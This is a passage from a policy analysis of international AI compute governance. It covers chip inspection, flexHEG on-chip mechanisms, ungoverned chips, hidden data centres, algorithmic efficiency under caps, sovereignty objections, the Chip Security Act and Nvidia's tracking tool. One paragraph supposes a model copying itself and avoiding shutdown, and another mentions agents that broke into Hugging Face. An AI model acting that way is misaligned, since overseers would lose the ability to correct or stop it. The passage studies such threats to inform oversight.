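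States would also have to decide who inspects. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, while the IAEA inspects on behalf of its members. Baker and colleagues think a country might more easily trust a third party not to steal its secrets or sabotage its equipment. However, a new agency could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. The IAEA relies heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites.

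Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. But inspectors still lack a secure, private and affordable way to check hardware, and developing one is part of that preparation.

Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. An inspector can measure them with an independent instrument, and any trained expert can confirm the result. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that nothing comparable exists for detecting harmful outcomes from AI systems in advance. The guarantee processor is similarly hard to check because one with a hidden flaw could weigh the same as a sound one and pass the same routine tests.

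Stealing an AI model also differs from stealing nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, and if someone removes that much, the accounts should show a shortage. Copying a model's weights creates no shortage because the original stays in place. The agency can wait one, three or twelve months between visits to most sites because turning diverted material into a weapon takes time, but a stolen model can run as soon as someone loads it onto other chips.

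## Chips and methods the system would miss

### What coverage means

A guarantee processor can apply rules only to the AI chips it monitors. Coverage is the share of dangerous AI work that developers would have to do on those chips, and it depends on how much compute that work needs. Few organisations own enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but many more could do one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Coverage can be poor even if nearly all chips are governed. If 99% of a world stock of 20 million H100s had the mechanism, 200,000 would still lack it. At the working speed used earlier, one owner holding all of those could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. If 2,000 owners held 100 each, any one of them would need about 79 years. States would therefore need to know how large a cluster someone could assemble from ungoverned chips. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a similar principle, that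 an agreement must control any capacity large enough to break it.

### Chips already sold

None of the AI chips in use today has a flexHEG. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google holds the computing power of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The 20.2 million "chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten cite are probably the same total, so the number of physical chips may be different.

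Those figures run to the end of 2025. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives Epoch's estimate that the peak arithmetic capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the stock would have reached about 32 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so their records would account for most of it. Epoch could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company, and it attributed 1.12 million of those to China.

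Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Inspectors could use a list of owners to find a data centre, but they would still have to learn whose work it was running. In September 2026, Epoch began publishing separate estimates of the compute that five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Epoch's ownership figures are a useful start, but they rest on company disclosures and analysts' estimates and are too uncertain to show that a state has declared every chip.

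If every new chip had the mechanism from now on and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips would make up 38% of total capacity after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. The older chips would matter less for the largest training runs, but they could still do everything they can do today.

Older chips' share of the capacity for running AI agents would fall faster. Epoch estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the same year, mainly because Nvidia's newer chips handle the work much better. It calculates that one GB300 can do eight times as much of this work as an H200, a slightly improved H100. If the next generation had flexHEGs, rules on supervising agents could therefore cover much of this capacity fairly soon. But these are theoretical capacities, and in a test with one AI model the GB300 achieved about half the calculated amount. Epoch also expects a smaller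 gain from Nvidia's next platform, about 2.2-fold per chip.

### Secret factories and hidden data centres

A secret factory for frontier AI chips is unlikely in the near future. It would need lithography machines that only ASML makes, advanced packaging, which TSMC dominates, and high-bandwidth memory, which only three firms produce. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert plant is currently infeasible because it would have to be so large and complex. It could become feasible later if much simpler chips were enough for dangerous work.

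A state could more easily divert chips from a legal factory or buy them through intermediaries. Aarne and Petrie point to American export controls on AI chips. After the United States tightened its definition of the controlled chips in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. The definition evidently covered the right chips, but it did not stop buyers from getting them.

The diverted chips would need a building, power and cooling. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its large cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

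Electricity records have similar limits. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out to a power company, but factories and cryptocurrency mines can produce one too. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner actively hides it. A cluster of 10,000 would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, like the 10,000 lost chips considered earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit relies on one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

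### Consumer GPUs and scattered training

Aarne and Petrie say that Nvidia's best gaming GPUs are not dramatically weaker for AI than its data-centre chips, and may offer better value. They would still exempt consumer GPUs, because they doubt that enough exist for a large secret project and think that a buyer who tried to acquire a substantial share would attract attention. Inspectors could also ask distributors to prove that a random sample had gone to ordinary customers. A small tax on fast networking or general-purpose use could encourage manufacturers to sell restricted devices, like games consoles.

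The exemption for gaming GPUs is safer for large training runs than for small ones. If a gaming GPU worked at a quarter of the speed of an H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 of them just under four months. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 1,000 in the same time, which someone could buy from many different shops. Connecting the GPUs efficiently would be difficult, so either run could need considerably more of them.

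A developer could also spread a training run over several sites, as startups have done with smaller models. If the same methods worked at a larger scale, a state might divide 10,000 H100s among ten buildings, each too small for satellites to identify reliably. But it would have ten sites to conceal and more staff who might reveal them. Ansari notes that classifiers become less accurate at recognising AI training when a developer divides it among cloud providers.

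Aarne and Petrie expect that nobody will ever be able to train a model near the frontier on large numbers of home computers. They also think flexHEG devices could detect and block attempts to use them for distributed training. The devices could not do this at sites that have only ungoverned chips.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

If better algorithms and data divide the compute needed for a capability by *r* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. The table applies this formula over two years to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column gives the training time on 1,000 H100s, a cluster that satellites would probably miss.

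| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.9 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 322 days |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 days |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 11 days |

With a threefold gain, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would still barely prevent this run after two years. With a sixfold gain, developers could complete it well under the cap. With a sixteenfold gain, the run would be legal even under the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft agreement, although it would need approval.

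Estimates of the real rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate of roughly two- to sixfold a year. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) looked for newer models that matched older frontier models with less compute. Its results ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but it had few data points and called the method "quite unreliable". The sixteenfold rate is well within the paper's range, but the results are weak evidence for any particular number.

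A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A cap could therefore hold for several years and then fail after one discovery. The paper also found much smaller gains in small training runs. An earlier estimate put the total improvement over a decade at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year, but the paper found that it could have been as little as 20-fold in runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gains at the frontier may therefore not fully carry over to smaller projects, although those runs are millions of times smaller than the ones in the table and don't show what a cluster of 1,000 H100s could achieve.

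States could lower the cap each year, but the rules would apply to more and more people. To keep up with a sixfold annual gain, states would have to divide the cap by 36 over two years. This is one reason Scher and colleagues propose restricting research.

### Whether governing the frontier is enough

Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms usually help large projects as well as small ones. Developers with more compute should therefore stay ahead, and they could use their stronger systems to defend against weaker ones, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers find them. An agreement would then need to cover only the frontier as it moved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, which supports the idea that large developers can keep their lead.

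But a binding cap would stop that growth. If every law-abiding developer had to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, a secret project with 1,000 H100s could match their largest permitted run in 29 days. Large developers could still run many more copies of their models, but they could not use their extra chips to train a stronger one. The reply therefore works better for rules about testing and supervision, which let frontier models keep improving, than for a strict limit on training.

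Loss of control is also a harder case than competition between developers. A model that can copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown may be dangerous even when a better model exists elsewhere. Defenders would have to notice it in time, protect ordinary computers as well as their own, and keep control of the stronger system they used. Having more compute doesn't guarantee that they could do any of this. But a smaller developer's model might be easier to contain if the frontier developers had already studied the same capability and prepared for it.

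The time states would have to prepare depends on how fast efficiency improves. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years if efficiency tripled each year, 2.6 years if it rose sixfold each year, or 1.7 years if it rose sixteenfold. Governing the frontier could give them that much warning, provided developers recognised the danger when it first appeared and shared what they knew.

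Petrie and colleagues concede that flexHEGs would probably govern only the most compute-intensive AI. Confining frontier models to approved devices would not stop someone from training a similar model independently once better algorithms made that affordable.

### A census and a register

Aarne and Petrie propose a census to find the chips already in use, based on chipmakers' sales records, government registers and companies' export-control records. States could then recall some chips to add flexHEGs. They could set a low threshold for registering the others, because registration is cheap and would make it easier to extend the rules later.

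The international body would also register data centres, chip factories and chipmaking machines, and inspectors would visit a random selection of each. They would look for undeclared clusters at data centres and check that no factory production line was making unregistered AI chips. They would also check that chipmaking machines were still at their declared sites, because someone could use a missing machine in a secret factory.

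A government could pressure its companies to falsify their records, so intelligence agencies would search for what the registers missed. They might look for unexplained buildings in satellite images, industrial sites that could become data centres, or front companies buying equipment. They might also notice sudden changes in leading AI researchers' behaviour that suggested they had joined a secret project. Aarne and Petrie hope to reduce the compute missing from the registers to an amount comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer GPUs.

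Much of this work could start before new chips exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technology for tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and watching for new factories as highly ready. It gives low ratings to location tracking built into chips, other hardware-enabled controls and limits on consumer computers. A high rating means only that no technical obstacle remains, so governments would still have to agree to the inspections. The paper recommends starting international chip tracking soon because it will become harder with time.

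### How long new hardware would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that governed chips would take over frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers begin active work. Manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEGs to all leading chip designs, and older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development. If active work began in late 2026, governed chips would take over between mid-2030 and late 2034.

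The second part of the estimate assumes that the stock of compute keeps growing quickly. If growth slowed, older chips would stay competitive for longer. An agreement that limited chip production could therefore delay the replacement of ungoverned chips, unless states also retrofitted those chips or shut them down.

AI is changing much faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of compute tripled in 2025. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would use nearly 400 times as much compute after 3.7 years. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were already running on ungoverned chips. Petrie and Aarne chose their 2027 target partly because companies planned to build very large data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might keep using them for AI development afterwards. Much of that construction will now go ahead without flexHEGs.

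In the meantime, states could govern existing chips with less secure methods. Inspectors could seal and film the servers, and data centres could replace their network cards with versions that contain a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne think such retrofits could be especially important in countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips, since those countries may keep using older ones. Manufacturers could also issue firmware that requires an operating licence, though an attacker with physical access might get around it. On a poorly protected chip, the attacker can get altered firmware accepted by briefly disturbing the power supply as the chip checks the firmware's signature.

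Cloud companies could help even sooner. They already record which chips each customer rents, how long the rental lasts and how much power the machines use. Regulators could use these records to look for large training runs, and could require the companies to verify their customers' identities. Ansari rates the use of such records as currently deployable. However, each company's records cover only its own customers, and a developer could split its work among several companies or use its own data centre.

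### The case for lower expectations

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing policy, has argued for tempering enthusiasm about on-chip mechanisms. There is good reason for caution, since the large stock of ungoverned chips would take years to replace. Simpler methods may also achieve some of the same aims much sooner. Heim and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, rate monitoring through cloud companies' existing data as "highly feasible".

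Petrie and Aarne agree that, under domestic law, trusted intermediaries such as cloud companies could check how customers use chips. They see flexHEGs as most useful between rival states, which may not trust any company to do the checking.

Petrie and colleagues also accept that flexHEGs may arrive too late, or that inspections and other simple methods may make them unnecessary if states trust each other enough. They still want research to begin soon because partial results could be useful. For example, even a few trusted prototypes could let states test each other's models privately. This is a reasonable argument for funding the research, but an agreement made in the next few years would have to rely mainly on registers, inspections and changes to existing machines.

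Waiting for better hardware could also make an agreement harder to enforce. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated in roughly the time it would take to develop and deploy flexHEGs. If more countries learned to make advanced chips, states would have more factories to watch and more governments to persuade.

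## National sovereignty over compute

Sovereignty over compute is a state's authority and practical ability to decide which computations run on the chips in its territory. Many governments would expect to lose some of it by joining a chip agreement, because the agreement would give other states some influence over what may run on those chips. But people in this debate use "sovereignty" to mean several things, and a state can gain one of them while giving up another.

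### Three meanings of sovereignty

A state has legal authority over the chips in its territory when its own laws determine who may use them and for what, but foreign law can compete with that authority. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under this rule, a data centre abroad can need an American licence before it starts using certain chips already in its possession to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. A Malaysian operator could therefore need the US government's permission for something that Malaysian law allows.

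Sovereignty can also mean that no other state can shut off a country's compute. A chip that needs a foreign government's licence to keep working will stop when the licence runs out, whatever laws the owner's parliament passes. The danger is greatest in the armed forces. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a country's military consisted largely of AI systems, whoever controlled those systems would in effect control the country.

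A state with full control of its own chips could still be overpowered by a rival with much better AI, so sovereignty can also mean security against such a rival. Aarne and Petrie fear that a lead in AI would keep growing, because advanced AI speeds up research on still better AI and on other technology, including weapons. For illustration, if two states started level and one doubled its AI capability every year while the other took two years, the faster state would be four times ahead after four years and 16 times ahead after eight. A state that was falling behind might therefore want to act early. Aarne and Petrie think this could lead to attacks or reckless development even if an agreement had already dealt with loss of control.

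### Promises not to overpower other states

Aarne and Petrie use "sovereignty guarantee" to mean a promise that a state's AI development will not threaten other states' security, even if that state becomes far richer and more advanced than they are. The guarantee does not cover other states' control over their own chips.

A state could promise not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, such as highly advanced missile defences. That would protect nuclear powers and the allies they defend. It could also promise not to deploy powerful new non-nuclear weapons for attack, which would protect everyone else too.

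Both promises would be hard to check. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 without special chips. But nobody can list in advance every invention that might defeat a nuclear deterrent, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor a state's whole research effort. Aarne and Petrie think this might be possible if AI systems running on flexHEG devices did most of the research, though it would be very intrusive. They also imagine drones whose AI has verifiably been trained to refuse offensive missions, which they call one of the most speculative ideas in their report. States would first have to agree on what counts as offensive, and they might disagree about, for example, a strike on a missile launcher inside enemy territory.

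Under a "balance-of-power guarantee", states would promise to keep AI from greatly changing the relative power of the major states. They could cap the compute used to train each model, or the total number of AI chips each state deploys, which they could check without flexHEGs by tracking chips. But algorithms would keep improving under either cap, and a state with more chips could run more AI researchers to improve them faster. Capping capabilities would be more direct, but it would need tests that a determined developer could not cheat.

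States could also share their leading models. Another state's flexHEG devices could run a developer's model while preventing the developer from taking it back or seeing how that state used it, and preventing the state from extracting the weights or removing the safeguards. The developer could still charge a market price. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would have to enforce the duty to share through ordinary diplomacy, because a chip can't easily confirm that a model has reached everyone entitled to it.

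Leading states would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, because it would let them keep their lead. Lagging states have reason to want a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have military and economic leverage. If lagging states accepted a sovereignty guarantee and an unforeseen weapon appeared ten years later, they would have to negotiate from a much weaker position.

This disagreement could complicate even an agreement limited to loss of control. A cap on training compute limits dangerous models, but it also holds back whichever state is ahead. That state might resist a cap it would accept on safety grounds alone, while a state that is behind might demand a lower cap than safety requires.

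### The sovereignty objection

The case against enforced norms can be set out as an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. A state has sovereignty over its compute only if no outsider can stop it from running what it chooses.
2. Safety norms enforced in hardware give outsiders the power to stop it.
3. A state that accepts such norms therefore gives up sovereignty over its compute.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but each is open to challenge.

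Under international law, a state can be sovereign and still be subject to outside restraints. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the Kiel Canal open to ships of all countries at peace with it, but in 1921 Germany refused passage to the British steamship *Wimbledon*, which was carrying munitions for Poland. Germany argued that letting the ship through would breach its neutrality in the conflict between Poland and Russia. In 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany. The judges accepted that the treaty restricted how Germany could use its sovereign rights, but held that the right to make such commitments is itself part of sovereignty.

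By that reasoning, a state that joins a chip agreement is exercising its legal authority. But Germany was still able to stop the ship, and the court could only order it to pay damages afterwards. An enforcing chip would remove the ability to break the promise, which could matter a great deal in an emergency. Two of the dissenting judges, Dionisio Anzilotti and Max Huber, argued that if a treaty is unclear, courts should not read it as limiting a state's right to protect its own security. Because a chip would apply the rule as written, it would leave no room for the kind of argument a court can consider.

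Germany had also signed the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power. If consent under that much pressure is enough, the legal argument offers little reassurance to an importer that accepts governed chips because it can't get any others.

No state can meet the demand for complete freedom today. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips, so every state depends on other countries for at least some of its future chips. A more realistic standard is that no single foreign state should be able to stop a computation at will.

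Chips that only verify do not give outsiders the power to stop a state from using its compute. If a state refused to provide proof, other governments might impose sanctions, but they can already do that for any reason. A cautious state would still want to know that a firmware update could not turn a verifying chip into an enforcing one against its owner's will.

Chips that enforce safety norms give outsiders some power over the countries that use them, though how much depends on who has to agree before a chip stops. If a licence from any one of several major states were enough to keep a chip running, it would stop only if all of them refused. An importer with one reliable ally among them would be safe from having its chips shut down by the others. But a single careless licensor could keep every dangerous project going.

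Aarne and Petrie also discuss a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI compute. They don't expect blocs to use it often. It would be meant to give a lagging bloc enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They compare it to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which states deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A mutual veto would give outsiders the power that the objection warns about, but each bloc would have the same power over the other.

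The sovereignty objection is therefore strongest against licences controlled by one foreign government and weakest against verification. A common ruleset falls in between. No state could lift the rules by itself, but a state that was an approver would have a say in them, because they could not change without its cryptographic signature.

### Chipmakers, importers and renters

How much a state gives up also depends on where it gets its compute. The table applies the argument to three kinds of state.

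| | Verification only | Common ruleset | Licences from one foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Makes its own chips** | Can refuse to give proof and accept the diplomatic cost | Can leave over several years by making ungoverned chips | Has little reason to accept |
| **Imports chips** | Can refuse, but may lose future supplies | Is bound, with a say only if it is an approver | Can lose its existing chips within one licence period |
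| **Rents capacity abroad** | Relies on the cloud company to provide proof | Is bound by the rules on the company's chips | Can lose access if the company loses its licences |

A state that makes its own chips has the most freedom to leave a ruleset, but Aarne and Petrie expect leaving to be gradual. The state's existing chips would stay bound by the rules while its factories switched to making ungoverned ones, so other states would have time to react. States could make leaving harder by dividing the supply chain so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone. Each bloc would then depend on the others, which would be a larger concession than accepting the rules.

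China is trying to make more of its own chips, but it still buys foreign equipment to do so. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Dutch equipment maker ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. A bill before Congress, the Match Act, would direct American officials to negotiate with allies over such sales and then impose controls beyond America's borders. That would also give the Netherlands less control over what its own companies sell.

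An embargo is much less drastic for a country that imports chips than a remote shutdown. If foreign suppliers stopped selling to it, the chips it already had would keep working, and its share of global compute would shrink only as other countries' stocks grew. If its chips needed licences to run, a foreign government that controlled the licences could shut them all down by letting the licences expire. An importer could reasonably accept rules on compute but find the same rules intolerable if its main supplier controlled the licences.

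A state that rents computing capacity abroad already lacks legal authority over the chips. The host country can regulate them, and the cloud company can end the contract. A flexHEG would not change that, although its encryption could help stop the company from reading the renter's data. A common ruleset might be an improvement for the renting state, because the limits would be known in advance and would also apply to the cloud company's other customers.

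Rented compute can be insecure, as Chinese AI companies have already found. Some rented overseas data centres full of Nvidia chips that they could not buy directly, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this loophole, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies now also need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The rule was aimed at China, but those five countries also lost some control over which chips they could import.

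### The US Chip Security Act

Nobody has yet offered states an agreed system of governed chips, so the closest evidence of how they might react comes from American export controls. The United States sets these controls alone, to keep advanced chips out of China.

In May 2025, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced AI chips to have a way to check their location before export. The requirement would also apply to transfers within a foreign country, according to The Lobby News' summary, *Chip Security Act*. A sale between two companies in Singapore could therefore come under an American tracking rule. Chipmakers would also have to tell the US government if they suspected their chips had reached prohibited users, The Standard reports.

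The bill leaves some choice of method. Infobae, an Argentine news site that drew on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, lists inspections, sworn statements by companies and signals from the chips. The signals would be the hardest to evade, and in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, found that they would also be the cheapest.

A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee would have let companies headquartered in the United States certify that they still had all their chips, provided they kept secure control of them. It listed no equivalent option for companies headquartered elsewhere. This may make sense as export control, since American officials can more easily punish American companies. But a foreign government would see its own companies treated as less trustworthy on its own soil.

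The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026. Congress's budget office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that the chairman was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure is likely to become law, but it had not done so as of 4 December 2026.

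If passed, the Act would only let officials locate a chip, not disable one that had gone astray. An earlier version deferred more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. CSIS warned that poorly calibrated controls could erode the trust that America's dominance in chips depends on.

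### The chip industry's objections

Chip companies argued that the requirement might not work. In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress for a full technical review before it legislated, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026, the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible.

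The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replied that the industry was setting an impossible condition. The trade groups wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale before the law took effect, but opposed the law that would deploy it at that scale. The Action Fund also pointed to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100.

Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle. Transformer cites an estimate that timing the chips' replies would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. That is more than the figure from Brass and Aarne given earlier, but far less than the $2.4 billion that Nvidia made from less advanced chips sold to China and its region in the three months to October 2026. The original bill's 180-day deadline is a stronger objection, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. James Petrie,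 who co-wrote the flexHEG reports, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. If so, no redesign would be needed.

Nvidia's own conduct has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said he asked Nvidia's representatives whether the company could comply, and they told him of course it could. They never put this in writing, and Infobae reports that Nvidia did not confirm his account or respond to requests for comment. By the end of November, Nvidia was requiring some customers to use its own tracking tool.

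The industry's other concern, which is harder to test, was that foreign customers would stop trusting tracked chips and buy from competitors such as Huawei. Transformer noted in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and quantity, so many buyers had no good alternative. They might keep buying American chips for now while funding the development of alternatives.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

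On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They would use the tool to show American officials which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

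Fleet Intelligence is a program that runs on the customer's servers and sends data from the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program is open source and can read data but not change how a chip works. On newer chips, it also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. In late 2025, when Nvidia was still demonstrating the feature privately, an official told reporters that it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World. The plan at that time was to let customers choose whether to install it.

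The tool verifies and does not enforce, so by the argument above it should be relatively easy for a foreign state to accept. But the information goes to an American company for American officials to check, and the state hosting the data centre has no formal role. The neocloud can refuse only by risking its supply of Nvidia chips.

It is not yet clear how strict the requirement will be. Nvidia has not given a starting date, explained exactly how it will confirm locations during an audit, or disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were several times as powerful as an H100, together they would be a small share of the world's stock.

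Some affected companies seem willing to cooperate if they get something in return. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and were slowing business with honest customers. But he also said his company would use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lawmakers suggested that better chip security could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. An importer might find it fair to give up some privacy about its chips in return for more of them, but it would still have no say if the U.S. government later changed the terms.

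### A proposal for licences

Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, it would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to check its licence before connecting. He told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop chips from starting up unless they were licensed under export controls.

A licence check would take more control from an importer than a tracking tool, because it could stop a chip from working, not just show Washington where the chip is. The sovereignty objection would be strongest if only the United States issued the licences. Lau and colleagues report that Foster's party will control both chambers of Congress from January. This may improve the bill's chances, but Foster has not yet introduced it, and the details could change.

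In 2025, Nvidia rejected this kind of control in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It pointed out that hospital scanners and air-traffic systems use its GPUs. Foster's plan differs from a secret backdoor because it would operate openly and cover only advanced processors. However, an importer would still have to worry about a licence expiring during a dispute with Washington.

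Foster's plan also makes the Chip Security Act look more far-reaching to foreign governments, because a government that accepted location tracking in 2026 could then find that its next shipment of chips required an American licence to run.

### China's suspicion of American chips

In mid-2025, soon after the United States lifted restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer. Nvidia had made the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, and Nvidia denied that one existed. TRT World later reported that the regulator had also questioned whether location-tracking features could give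 the United States access to secure systems.

Estimating a chip's location from signal delays requires neither a kill switch nor access to the customer's data, as Transformer explains. But China can't easily confirm that the chip contains nothing else. The manufacturer decides which firmware its chips accept, so a later update could change a tracking feature that is harmless today. Nvidia is also subject to American law, which limits how much Beijing can trust its assurances.

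China had other reasons to be wary of Nvidia's chips. It wanted to build up its own chip industry, and American policy on what it could buy kept changing. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China, according to Lau and colleagues. China might have distrusted American chips even if nobody had proposed tracking them. The regulator's complaints are good evidence that trust was low, but not of how much tracking contributed to the distrust.

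### The drive for sovereign AI

Other countries have also become uneasy about relying on foreign technology. Many now pursue "sovereign AI", meaning domestic control over the data, compute, skilled people and energy needed for AI. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes a strong form, in which every input is domestic, from a weak form, in which trusted allies control some inputs. By then, most countries had settled for the weak form, for example by using Nvidia's chips or open Chinese models.

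In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three tiers for access to American chips. Eighteen countries would have almost unrestricted access, most others would face caps, and about 25 adversaries could import practically none. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before most of it had taken effect, but importers had seen that the US government might ration their supply.

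Many sovereign AI projects still run on American chips. According to Quiver Quantitative, an investment-data service, South Korea's government and large companies plan to deploy more than 250,000 Nvidia GPUs. If these could all work together, each at the working speed of an H100, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Digital Watch's *NVIDIA expands global AI Cloud network to support sovereign and agentic AI* reports that Nvidia advertises its network of cloud partners on six continents as a way to meet national demand. These projects give a country legal authority over the machines and some protection against a foreign cloud company cutting it off. The country still depends on its chip supplier, and a licence requirement like Foster's could apply to some of these projects.

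ActuIA's *Foster Bill*, an article in the French AI trade press, called Foster's original plan a significant obstacle to technological sovereignty for all countries, not only China. Frazier is more worried that countries seeking independence will come to see every foreign dependency as a weakness, and will then put their money and talent into military AI. If he is right, controls imposed by one supplier could encourage other states to build separate chip industries, which would make a later agreement harder to enforce.

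Frazier instead proposes agreements in which sharing is the default and countries get more advanced technology as they accept more transparency. Members would submit to technical monitoring and inspections, and those that complied would get preferential access to scarce goods such as advanced chips. He concedes that members would have to give up some domestic control. Unlike under current export policy, countries could choose their level of access and would take on reciprocal commitments.

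### From imposed controls to agreed ones

American chip controls have met resistance even when they could only track a chip's location. Nvidia's denials could not settle Chinese doubts about a device that China had no part in designing. Importers without a good alternative have been more willing to accept the controls, but the evidence for this comes mostly from companies that want to keep buying or selling chips, and their governments may disagree.

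Under an agreement between states, China could help design the device, inspect its production and veto new rules. A refusal to accept tracking by an American company doesn't show that China would reject those terms. Chinese leaders might still reject them if they object to any foreign influence over their military's compute, however fairly the parties share it.

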